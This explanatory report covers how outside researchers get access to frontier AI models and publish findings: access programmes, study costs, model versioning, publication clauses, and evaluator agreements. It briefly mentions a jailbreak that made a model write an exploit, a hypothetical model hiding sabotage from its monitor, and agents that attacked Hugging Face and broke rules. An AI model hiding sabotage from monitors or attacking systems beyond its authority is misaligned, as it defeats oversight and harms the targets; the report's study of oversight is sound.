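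An independent researcher can apply only for Anthropic's lowest access tier. She has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. In most cases she must also let Anthropic retain her data, which could be a problem if she works with a confidential test set. A university can apply as an organisation, but for Red Team Access it would need evidence such as certified testers or published security work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

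Approval removes some technical obstacles but is not a safe harbour. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, and the company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme is for people who use Claude to do security work, and by default it covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. A researcher testing how Claude itself behaves as an attacker in a simulated network is doing something different, so she should describe the experiment in her application and not assume that approval covers it.

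OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic promised trusted access for biology in August 2026.

No verification programme like those for cyber work seems to have been public for AI research in mid-2026. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* who listed the cyber programmes could not recall one. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* mentions "several verification programs" but names only the cyber one, so the company's application portal may list others. Vetting AI safety researchers is probably harder than vetting penetration testers, who can show a certificate and a client's authorisation. AI safety researchers have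 no standard credential, and help with training a model for a safety experiment would be just as useful to a competitor.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Some models reach the public API late or never. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and by June 2026 it had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Government bodies are not guaranteed access either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports from September that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models.

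Availability can also end without notice. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, days after Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write an exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that both models returned at the start of July. Anyone partway through a study with either model in June would have had to wait or switch models.

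*Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should have access to the same models as employees of the leading companies, and that this may matter more than a tenfold increase in their numbers. The argument depends on how fast AI speeds up research. If the best internal model makes its users only slightly more productive than last season's model, a delay of a few months costs outsiders little. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the same delay costs more every year. The post illustrates this with figures drawn from a forecasting model by AI Futures, for how many times faster AI makes software research:

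| Date in the forecast | Latest internal model | Model from six months earlier | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 3.3× | 25× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 9× | 189× |

These numbers are speculative, and the post's author expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders mostly work on things that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software. But the general point would hold with much smaller numbers, provided that progress accelerates. A commenter adds that most people doing safety work will probably be outside the leading company when it matters most, since only one company can lead, and that even there managers may restrict the best model to a small group.

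The argument against parity is that every additional user adds to the risks of theft, copying and misuse that already lead developers to restrict access. Outsiders with special access would also attract hackers. The same commenter thinks the added risk would be small if there were, say, one outsider with access for every five employees. That seems right only if the outsiders' security is about as good as the company's, because thieves will look for the weakest account.

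OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators give them access to study its models, which differs from access to use them. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will examine some unreleased models, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Neither arrangement clearly lets an evaluator use an unreleased model to speed up its other research. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, adds that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

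### What a study costs

Suppose a researcher wants to compare five models on 50 agent tasks and to run each task ten times, which makes 2,500 runs. Each run uses a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the cost is

2,500 × (1 × $4 + 0.05 × $20) = 2,500 × $5 = $12,500.

Input tokens make up four fifths of the bill because an agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If the conversation grows by 2,150 tokens a step, a run of 30 steps uses 2,150 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) ≈ 1 million input tokens. A run of 60 steps uses almost 4 million and costs about $18, so doubling the number of steps more than triples the cost.

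Caching, which discounts repeated text, can greatly reduce this cost. If 90% of the input were billed at a tenth of the normal price, the study would cost about $4,400. But the budget leaves out failed runs, pilot tests and any model used as a grader. Rare failures are also expensive to study. The 3,000 failure-free runs needed to put an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate would cost $15,000 for a single model at full price.

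Several schemes would cover a study of this size:

- Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) offers free API credits for safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. It gives no amount.
- Anthropic's fellows receive about $15,000 a month for computing over four months, according to Business Today (2026), so the study would use up most of one month's budget.
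- The US National AI Research Resource, a public scheme, distributed credits that companies had donated to its pilot. OpenAI gave $1.25 million for research on safety, evaluation and social impact, enough for 100 such studies. Anthropic also donated credits, but not for research on model safety.

Scientists may get more credits than safety researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project for using Claude in scientific research.

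Credits do not give researchers different access. Anthropic says its fellows mainly use public APIs and open models, so funding alone would not get a project past the filters. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a developer can favour research that suits its priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Researchers should ask before applying whether the company expects to see the results first, and should disclose any credits they accept.

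### Models that change under the same name

Repeating an API study requires the same model with the same filters, and a model's name may not guarantee either. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that most developers did not give enough information about versions, although Google offered fixed versions of Gemini with published end dates. Even a fixed version can behave differently if the developer changes the software around it. Google and OpenAI, for example, both added hidden text to users' prompts to make the people in generated images more diverse.

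Fable 5 shows how much can change in two months:

| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Release, with hidden limits on frontier AI development |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic decides to make those limits visible and warns of more false alarms |
| Later in June | Withdrawal |
| Start of July | Return with a new cyber classifier |
| 6 August | New biology classifier on Anthropic's own platform, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow |

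Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the July classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, so a jailbreak study done in June might get quite different results if repeated in July. In August, two researchers could both have reported testing "Claude Fable 5" but faced different biology filters, if one bought access from Anthropic and the other from Amazon. By then Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology, which would change the answers to flagged questions even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

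The fallback made early test results hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% (ranked second) when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% (ranked 94th) when refusals counted as failures. The difference suggests that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Both scores are useful, but neither measures only Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second mostly reflects how often the filter intervened.

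Testers could also miss a substitution. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts for 30 days and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

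Once a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment, however well the researcher has described it. She should look up the retirement date before she starts and leave time for reviewers to ask for more runs. It also helps to run the same tests on a model with public weights, since others can repeat that part of the study indefinitely. For the API models, she should record:

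- the exact model identifier, the provider and the dates of the first and last request
- the type of account, and any special access or relaxed filters
- all prompts and settings, including tools, reasoning effort and token limits
- how many requests the API refused, and how she scored them
- whether a fallback was on, and which model answered each request
- the full outputs, or the reason for withholding some of them.

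A researcher can check for unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same set of prompts at the start and end of a study. With 200 prompts, she would probably notice a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 20%, but could easily miss a rise to 13%.

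## Publication terms in university–company research agreements

A research agreement can remove many of the obstacles a researcher faces when she studies a model through an ordinary API account. The company can relax a filter, keep an old version of a model running or show her the raw chain of thought. In return, it usually wants some say over what she publishes. It may ask only for advance notice, or it may ask for the right to block a paper, and which of these the agreement grants can depend on a definition several pages away from the publication clause.

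### Five publication clauses

Most of what companies ask for falls under five clauses. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with illustrative wording.

| Clause | What the company can do | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that a paper is coming | "The university will notify the company when it submits a paper." |
| Comment | Read a draft and suggest changes | "The university will consider the company's comments in good faith." |
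| Patent delay | Hold up a paper for a fixed time | "The company may request a delay of up to 60 days to file a patent application." |
| Removal | Have specified information taken out | "The university will remove confidential information that the company identifies." |
| Approval | Block the paper | "The university will not publish without the company's written consent." |

Advance notice of publication gives the company time to prepare a reply but no control over the text. In its 2022 policy on sharing and publication, OpenAI welcomed papers based on its API and made such notice optional.

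A comment clause lets the company review a paper but not block its publication. Review can improve the paper, since the company may know that the researcher tested the wrong version of a model or misread an error message. It also lets the company press for softer wording, which a researcher who hopes to work with the company again may find hard to refuse.

Agreements allow publication delays for patenting because in many countries an inventor who publishes first can no longer patent the invention. Preparing an application need not take long, so universities limit the delay. Stanford's policy on openness in research, for example, allows up to 90 days for patenting or a sponsor's comments. Even a 90-day delay could leave a paper describing an AI product that no longer exists. Claude Fable 5 changed several times in its first 60 days. Most safety findings are not inventions, though, so a patent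 clause should rarely delay them.

A removal clause lets the company have trade secrets and personal data taken out of a paper, while an approval clause lets it refuse publication for any reason unless the contract limits its grounds. Researchers should also check what happens if the company doesn't reply. If a comment or removal clause sets a 30-day deadline, they can normally publish on day 31. An approval clause lets the company block a paper by not replying, because researchers can't publish without its consent.

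### When a removal right becomes a veto

The strength of a removal clause depends on what counts as confidential. The clearest example is Facebook's *Research Data Agreement*, a public contract for universities that wanted to study the company's data on elections and democracy through the academic-led programme Social Science One.

The publication clause requires researchers to send Facebook (now Meta) a draft at least 30 days before publication. Facebook may review it "solely to identify" confidential or personal information that the researchers must remove. After the review, the researchers have the right to publish.

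The definition of confidential information is much broader. It covers any non-public information that researchers obtain in connection with the project, including information about Facebook's policies, practices and software, but only if Facebook designates the information as confidential, in the contract or in writing. Under Facebook's *Upload policy* for its research tool, however, all data from Facebook count as confidential, so this condition gives researchers no protection for the data, where they most need it.

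Suppose a researcher calculates from these data that one group of users saw three times as many false stories as another. Under the contract, she is expected to publish findings like this ratio, but it also reveals something about confidential data. If Facebook told her to remove it and she disagreed, she could publish after the review period and risk a lawsuit. The main terms don't provide for a neutral person to settle the dispute, and the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's legal fees. Facebook could also end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

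A contract for AI research can create the same problem. Suppose a company lets a university read the raw chain of thought of an unreleased model, and the contract defines all non-public information the researchers obtain as confidential. The researchers find that the model hid sabotage from its monitor in 18 of 200 tasks. The company could suppress this finding without refusing consent to the paper, by having the model's name, the transcripts and the figure of 18 removed, since all of them are non-public. The paper might then contain only a statement that a language model sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

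A researcher can test a draft contract by assuming that the company will mark everything it provides as confidential, then asking whether she could still publish her main result. If not, the contract in effect gives the company a veto over publishing it.

Researchers disagreed about how restrictive Facebook's terms were. King and Persily negotiated the contract for Social Science One. In their commentary on it, *Research Data Agreement*, they stress that Facebook kept no right of approval, which they call a rare concession. They also promised that members of the programme's commission would publicly report any abuse of the review. The Financial Times reported that Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, a Princeton researcher who wanted to study political advertising on Facebook, withdrew his application because he found the contract's controls draconian. Both views are reasonable. The clause limits the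 grounds for removal, but a university with cautious lawyers might never publish over Facebook's objection.

Confidentiality also limits who can check a result. Under Meta's *Policy guide* on data sharing, researchers may not pass Facebook data to anyone else, even a journal that wants to verify the findings. The journal has to apply to Social Science One for its own access.

### Why many universities refuse approval clauses

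Academics need publications for their careers, and a doctoral student whose thesis depends on a blocked result may have nothing to submit. Universities also lose credibility if sponsors can choose which of their results are published. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey by Mello and colleagues in which about 85% of 107 US medical schools said they would reject contracts that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish.

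In the US, a university that accepts an approval clause can also lose an exemption from export-control rules. These rules restrict sending certain technology abroad, and they treat sharing it with a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's country. Without the exemption, a laboratory with foreign students would have to check what each student was allowed to see, and might need licences for some.

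The Export Administration Regulations exempt technology that arises from "fundamental research". This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The researchers must be free to publish, but a sponsor may review a draft to make sure that it does not disclose proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or to protect patent rights if the review causes only a temporary delay. If the sponsor can block publication for other reasons, the results are not exempt while that restriction lasts.

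Losing the exemption does not make the research illegal, because the strictest controls apply only to listed technology. The exemption covers what the researchers produce, but not the confidential software or model weights that a company lends them. In the Facebook contract, both sides promised not to disclose technology on US control lists, and left anything outside the least restricted category to a separate agreement. A frontier AI company may find this promise harder to make. Given the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a university should ask about export status before it gives foreign students access to a company's unreleased model.

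### Evidence from clinical trials

The best evidence on what companies and academics agree to comes from medicine. Kasenda and colleagues, in *PLoS Medicine*, obtained protocols for 647 randomised trials with industry involvement. Six research ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. The researchers recorded any publication terms in each protocol, then searched for the resulting journal article and compared the two.

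Of the 647 protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these (86.2%), the company had the right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. Another 39 placed no constraints on the academics, and the remaining 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda and colleagues could not see. The company had a right to review or disapprove manuscripts in 91.8% of the industry-sponsored trials whose protocols mentioned an agreement, compared with 25.6% of the investigator-sponsored ones.

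The 86% combines rights to review with rights to disapprove, so it is not the share of trials in which a company had a veto. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately but merged them because the wording was so ambiguous. They also summarise a smaller Danish study by Gøtzsche and colleagues that tried to count vetoes alone. It covered 88 protocols and found that industry sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

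Neither figure measures how often companies used their rights. Kasenda and colleagues found a full article for 61% of trials with a right to review or disapprove (240 of 393) and 72% of those without constraints (28 of 39). With only 39 unrestricted trials, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. They also did not ask investigators whether a company had interfered.

Of 268 published trials whose agreement was accessible, 197 had an article that did not mention the agreement. In another 18, the authors' statement suggested they were free to publish, although the protocol recorded a constraint. Companies could also influence the text without a clause in the agreement, because two thirds of all the articles had a company employee as a co-author.

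AI developers have similar incentives, since they also have a product to sell and control access to much of the evidence. But the percentages don't transfer to AI, because the protocols are more than 20 years old and journals have since tightened their disclosure rules. More importantly, Kasenda and colleagues could do this study only because ethics committees keep trial protocols on file. Language model tests that involve no human subjects generally need no ethics approval, so there is no comparable archive for counting publication clauses in AI safety research.

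### How blocked studies distort the evidence

Suppose universities complete 30 studies of a company's models, and 15 of them find a serious problem. The company blocks 40% of those 15 studies, which is six, and none of the others. Readers then see 24 studies, of which nine report a problem:

9 / 24 = 37.5%.

The true figure is 50%. In general, if a share p of all studies find a problem and the company blocks a share b of those, the share of published studies that report a problem is

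q = p(1 − b) / (1 − pb).

| Share of unfavourable studies blocked | Studies published | Published studies that report a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 50.0% |
| 20% | 27 | 44.4% |
| 40% | 24 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 21 | 28.6% |
| 80% | 18 | 16.7% |

All 24 published studies may be sound, so reading them more carefully would not reveal the distortion. Someone who knew b could calculate the true share with p = q / (1 − b(1 − q)), but outsiders cannot observe b.

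A public register would help if every team had to enter its study before starting. A reader who counted 30 entries but only 24 papers would know which six teams to ask about their results. Even without their answers, she could work out that the true figure lies between 30% (9 out of 30, if none of the six missing studies found a problem) and 50% (15 out of 30, if all of them did).

A missing paper does not prove that a company blocked it. Kasenda and colleagues found no full article for 40% of the trials they examined, and the figure was the same for industry-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials. Studies also run out of money, lose staff or produce results that nobody writes up. A register would therefore be more useful if each entry also gave the publication clause and, for abandoned studies, the reason.

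### The Meta election studies

The most closely observed partnership that did not require company approval to publish produced a set of studies on Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 US election. Facebook (2020) announced that 17 outside academics would work with its own researchers. It promised not to restrict their questions or conclusions, and said it could review papers to remove confidential or personal information but could not reject them. Facebook paid for the research, for which it hoped to recruit 200,000 to 400,000 adults, but the academics took no money from the company.

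The teams also wrote down their hypotheses and methods before they began, but kept these plans under embargo until each study appeared. Readers could then compare a published paper with its plan to check whether it had left out an inconvenient result. If a study never came out, its plan would have stayed hidden too, so readers can use a register to find missing studies only if it is public from the start.

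The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, two years after the earliest date Facebook had given. One finding was that changing what people saw in their feeds had not reduced polarisation during the campaign. Meta states in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

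Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disagreed in part. Facebook had invited him to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read working papers, emails and journal reviews. He wrote in *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he described it as "independence by permission" and argued that the project should not be a model for others.

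Wagner explains the judgement in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design, the interpretation and the final framing of the papers. But Meta could refuse a proposal on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them devise new platform changes that might reduce polarisation. They could test only variations such as a reverse-chronological feed or having people leave Facebook for a while. They did not have users' raw data, but they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

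The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who follows whom, but Meta refused to provide it for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another paper in the project was using. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

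Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and the academics agreed. Meta's researchers had told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to show large effects. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes Wagner as saying that one could see this as an attempt to make a reassuring first impression. He told Hendrix that there was also an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

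Meta had no veto over the papers, but it could still publish its own interpretation of them. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to evidence that key features of its platforms did not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the results, and *Science* also objected to them. The academics stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* argues more broadly that Meta should not be the one to decide when and to whom it reveals the emergency measures it took to protect the election.

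Much of this would apply to a university that studied an unreleased AI model on the developer's computers. Company staff might have to run the analyses, and the academics might not know which records existed. The developer would often have less reason to refuse data on privacy grounds, since many tests of a model involve no real users, but it would have more reason to refuse data to protect trade secrets. Most AI researchers would have less bargaining power than the 17 prominent academics, who had a public promise from Meta and a resident observer. But they could often repeat part of the work on a public model, whereas an experiment on Facebook's feed needs Meta's cooperation.

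### What is public about AI companies' terms

Companies tend to publish the terms of standard programmes with open applications and to keep negotiated agreements private. In March 2025, OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a consortium with 15 research institutions, and committed $50 million in grants, computing and API access. The announcement did not include the publication terms. Without the individual contracts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has a right to comment on papers, have information removed from them or block their publication. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have disclosed more about their contracts with nonprofit evaluators such as METR than about those with universities.

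Meta, which develops AI models and runs social networks, is one of the more open companies in this respect. Under its current terms for research tools, the tables, charts, code and statistics that researchers may take away as results generally cannot include confidential information or personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) reports that Meta can also require a review before researchers publish anything that uses sensitive data. These terms cover research on social media data, so they are not evidence of what Meta would ask of a university seeking inside access to its language models.

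Reddit, which supplies data to AI companies including OpenAI, goes further by requiring its staff to review research from its researcher programme before publication, according to Burnat and Davidson (2025) in *The Accountability Paradox*. They also report that about 34% of applications to the programme are approved, with most rejections on grounds of "scope concerns" and "resource limitations". The rate alone does not show that Reddit rejects critical projects, because some applications may have been badly prepared or too ambitious.

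Burnat and Davidson suspect bias in TikTok's approvals, which mostly went to projects on user behaviour or the platform's positive effects. Testing this would require the rejected proposals. If critical and uncritical proposals were approved at the same rate, the pattern would merely reflect what researchers had asked to study.

Some company grants are unrestricted gifts, which normally come without a publication clause. A researcher who pays for an ordinary API account signs no research agreement, though the terms of service still apply. For any closer collaboration, readers can check whether the paper says the company had a right to review or approve it. If the paper doesn't say, they can ask the authors or the university's contracts office. At a public university in the US, a public records request may produce the agreement, possibly with parts blacked out.

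### Influence without a veto

A company that never blocks a paper may still affect what academics study and how they write about it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies paid for plenty of useful science, but they steered money away from the effects of smoking and towards other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Internal documents released through lawsuits later revealed their motives. Abdalla and Abdalla have no similar documents from technology companies, so they do not claim that these companies mean to manipulate academics. They argue that funding distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to.

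"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be established, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The figure rises to 32 of 33 if past jobs, internships and support during graduate study also count.

Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 16 ethics researchers, so the true share with direct grants could be from 39% to 71%. Ethics researchers were also no more likely to have had such grants than AI researchers in general, of whom 48 out of 83 (also 58%) had received one. The survey is good evidence that industry money is widespread at four elite universities, but it does not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, so it doesn't show that the money changed anyone's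 findings.

Abdalla and Abdalla have more direct evidence from inside Google, which told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on certain topics, according to leaked documents. They suspect that grants to academics may go through similar public relations checks, but do not document this.

Fear of losing access could have a similar effect. In *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, Kirkham (2022) notes that companies help decide who gets grants, data, internships and jobs, and that their employees review papers for the main conferences. He argues that academics who depend on these companies will hesitate to criticise them. This is plausible, but he does not measure the effect. Self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no blocked manuscript, so a study would have to survey researchers in confidence or compare early drafts with published papers.

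The evidence for these effects is uneven:

| Effect | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Meta ruled out newly invented changes to its platform | Grants steer academics away from questions that companies dislike |
| Self-censorship | Google told its own scientists to be positive | Academics soften criticism to keep their funding |
| Delay | The first Meta papers came out two years later than the earliest date given | The company caused the delay or wanted it |
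| Fear of losing access | Facebook's contract let it end access on 30 days' notice | Researchers avoid critical work for this reason |
| Refusal of terms | One Princeton researcher withdrew his application | Many others never apply |

Industry funding also has measurable benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding publish more and that the money lets them pursue more novel topics. Färber and Tampakis (2023) found in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* that AI papers with at least one company author receive significantly more citations and online attention. These differences may arise partly because companies choose to fund and work with academics who were already productive, and because companies can pay for larger experiments.

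Avoiding company money would not make academics independent of companies. Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 87 used at least one pretrained model, and companies produce nearly all such models. Abdalla and Abdalla want universities to cut or severely limit their financial ties to the industry, but they concede that critical work is almost impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. A safety researcher may be able to replace a company's grant with public money, but only the company can give her its unreleased model.

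An industry-funded group can also publish more than other groups even when a company suppresses some of its work. Suppose an industry-funded group completes 40 studies and a company blocks four, while a group without industry funding completes 30 and publishes them all. The funded group still publishes more, 36 papers to 30, but the four blocked studies may be the ones a safety researcher most needs to read.

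## Who controls what outside evaluators publish

Outside evaluators such as METR often describe the terms of their agreements with AI companies in their own reports, so these agreements are easier to follow than those of universities. In 2023 evaluators worked under complete confidentiality. By October 2026 Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's findings, but not its veto over SecureBio's. The terms changed several times in between, not always in the evaluators' favour.

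### Testing under confidentiality agreements

METR grew out of ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Its findings were not formally expected to affect the release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4, and it never had the final version, which could handle longer inputs. OpenAI disclosed these limits in the system card. METR has since said that it did not audit either model.

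By 2025 OpenAI had a more settled policy, described in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. Evaluators of its o3 model could test early and near-final versions for up to several weeks through an API with the safety filters off, and in some cases could use a helpful-only or base model. Anyone who tested the model after release could publish freely, but findings from before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI also had "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". It published excerpts it had written or agreed with the evaluator, and sometimes its own summary, which it showed to the evaluator first.

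An evaluator could repeat some tests on the public model, but not those on a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). Testing those versions is the main reason to want access before release. Because OpenAI has the final say, a passage on METR or Apollo Research in a system card is OpenAI's text, and readers who want the evaluator's own view would need to look for a separate report.

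Two other companies gave less informative answers to the same survey. xAI had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI ticked four of the seven publication options, including a promise to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. But it wrote only that it intended to share its model with evaluators, whom it would not name, so nobody can check whether it kept the promise.

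METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, after OpenAI had approved it. METR described OpenAI's right to block conclusions in almost the same words in that report as in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, so the terms for this kind of test seem not to have changed in that time.

OpenAI's right to block publication could have covered one step in the Codex-Max report. METR estimated an upper limit on the time horizon that OpenAI's models might reach within six months. It assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in internal use 60 days earlier, calculated a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes, and settled on a cautious limit of 20 hours. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information about the assumptions, and METR became more confident in the limit. Readers can follow the calculation but cannot see that information,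 and OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion that relied on it.

METR published a summary of the assurances it had received from OpenAI, including that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR had not verified these statements. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report a month earlier, it could publish only the questions.

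The schedule was also tight. METR first received the model on 4 November. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft for review on 14 November.

METR partly defends the arrangement. Developers can share technical details more freely if they know the details will stay private, and METR thinks it reasonable for them to check a draft for accidental leaks. It also wanted to try out methods of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

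### A report that companies could not veto

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the first clear improvement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

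Each company could also leave the project for any reason, without METR telling the public, until it had approved the use of its information. This probably made recruitment easier, since companies would not want their departure to become news. But a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave. All four named companies stayed to the end, and readers cannot know whether any others left. The option to leave may also have given the companies more leverage in arguments over what to disclose, even though none of the four used it.

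Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Anthropic had been more open in its own sabotage report, marking each redaction where it occurred.

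METR also acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is normal scientific practice, provided that METR would have left out an equally weak compliment. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report does not support ranking the four companies or treating a lack of criticism of one of them as a good sign.

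### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

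OpenAI set the period the three researchers could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before it was published and did not check its claims.

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. In its first private report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited the team back for two days in early August. In the second report, the team noted that the data were still incomplete. OpenAI then arranged a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and supplied a more complete set of transcripts.

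The extra visits improved the report. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and the researchers first took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organised much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended after two days, they might have published this mistake.

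Even six days was short for this much material. The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. Each of the three researchers would have had to read more than 70 transcripts a day, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Mother Jones cites this as a reason to consider the study incomplete. The researchers also warned that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

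OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. The paraphrasing is a loss because an agent's exact words may matter in judging whether it knew that it was breaking the rules. The team marked every paraphrase with curly brackets and added angle brackets where it was unsure what the original meant.

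The report opens with a "redaction summary statement", which METR had also used in the Frontier Risk Report. In it, the authors state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Such a statement lets readers know whether the evidence they can see is roughly the evidence that mattered, without revealing secrets. It relies on the authors' judgement of what is important, and it would be most informative if they ever had to write that something important was missing.

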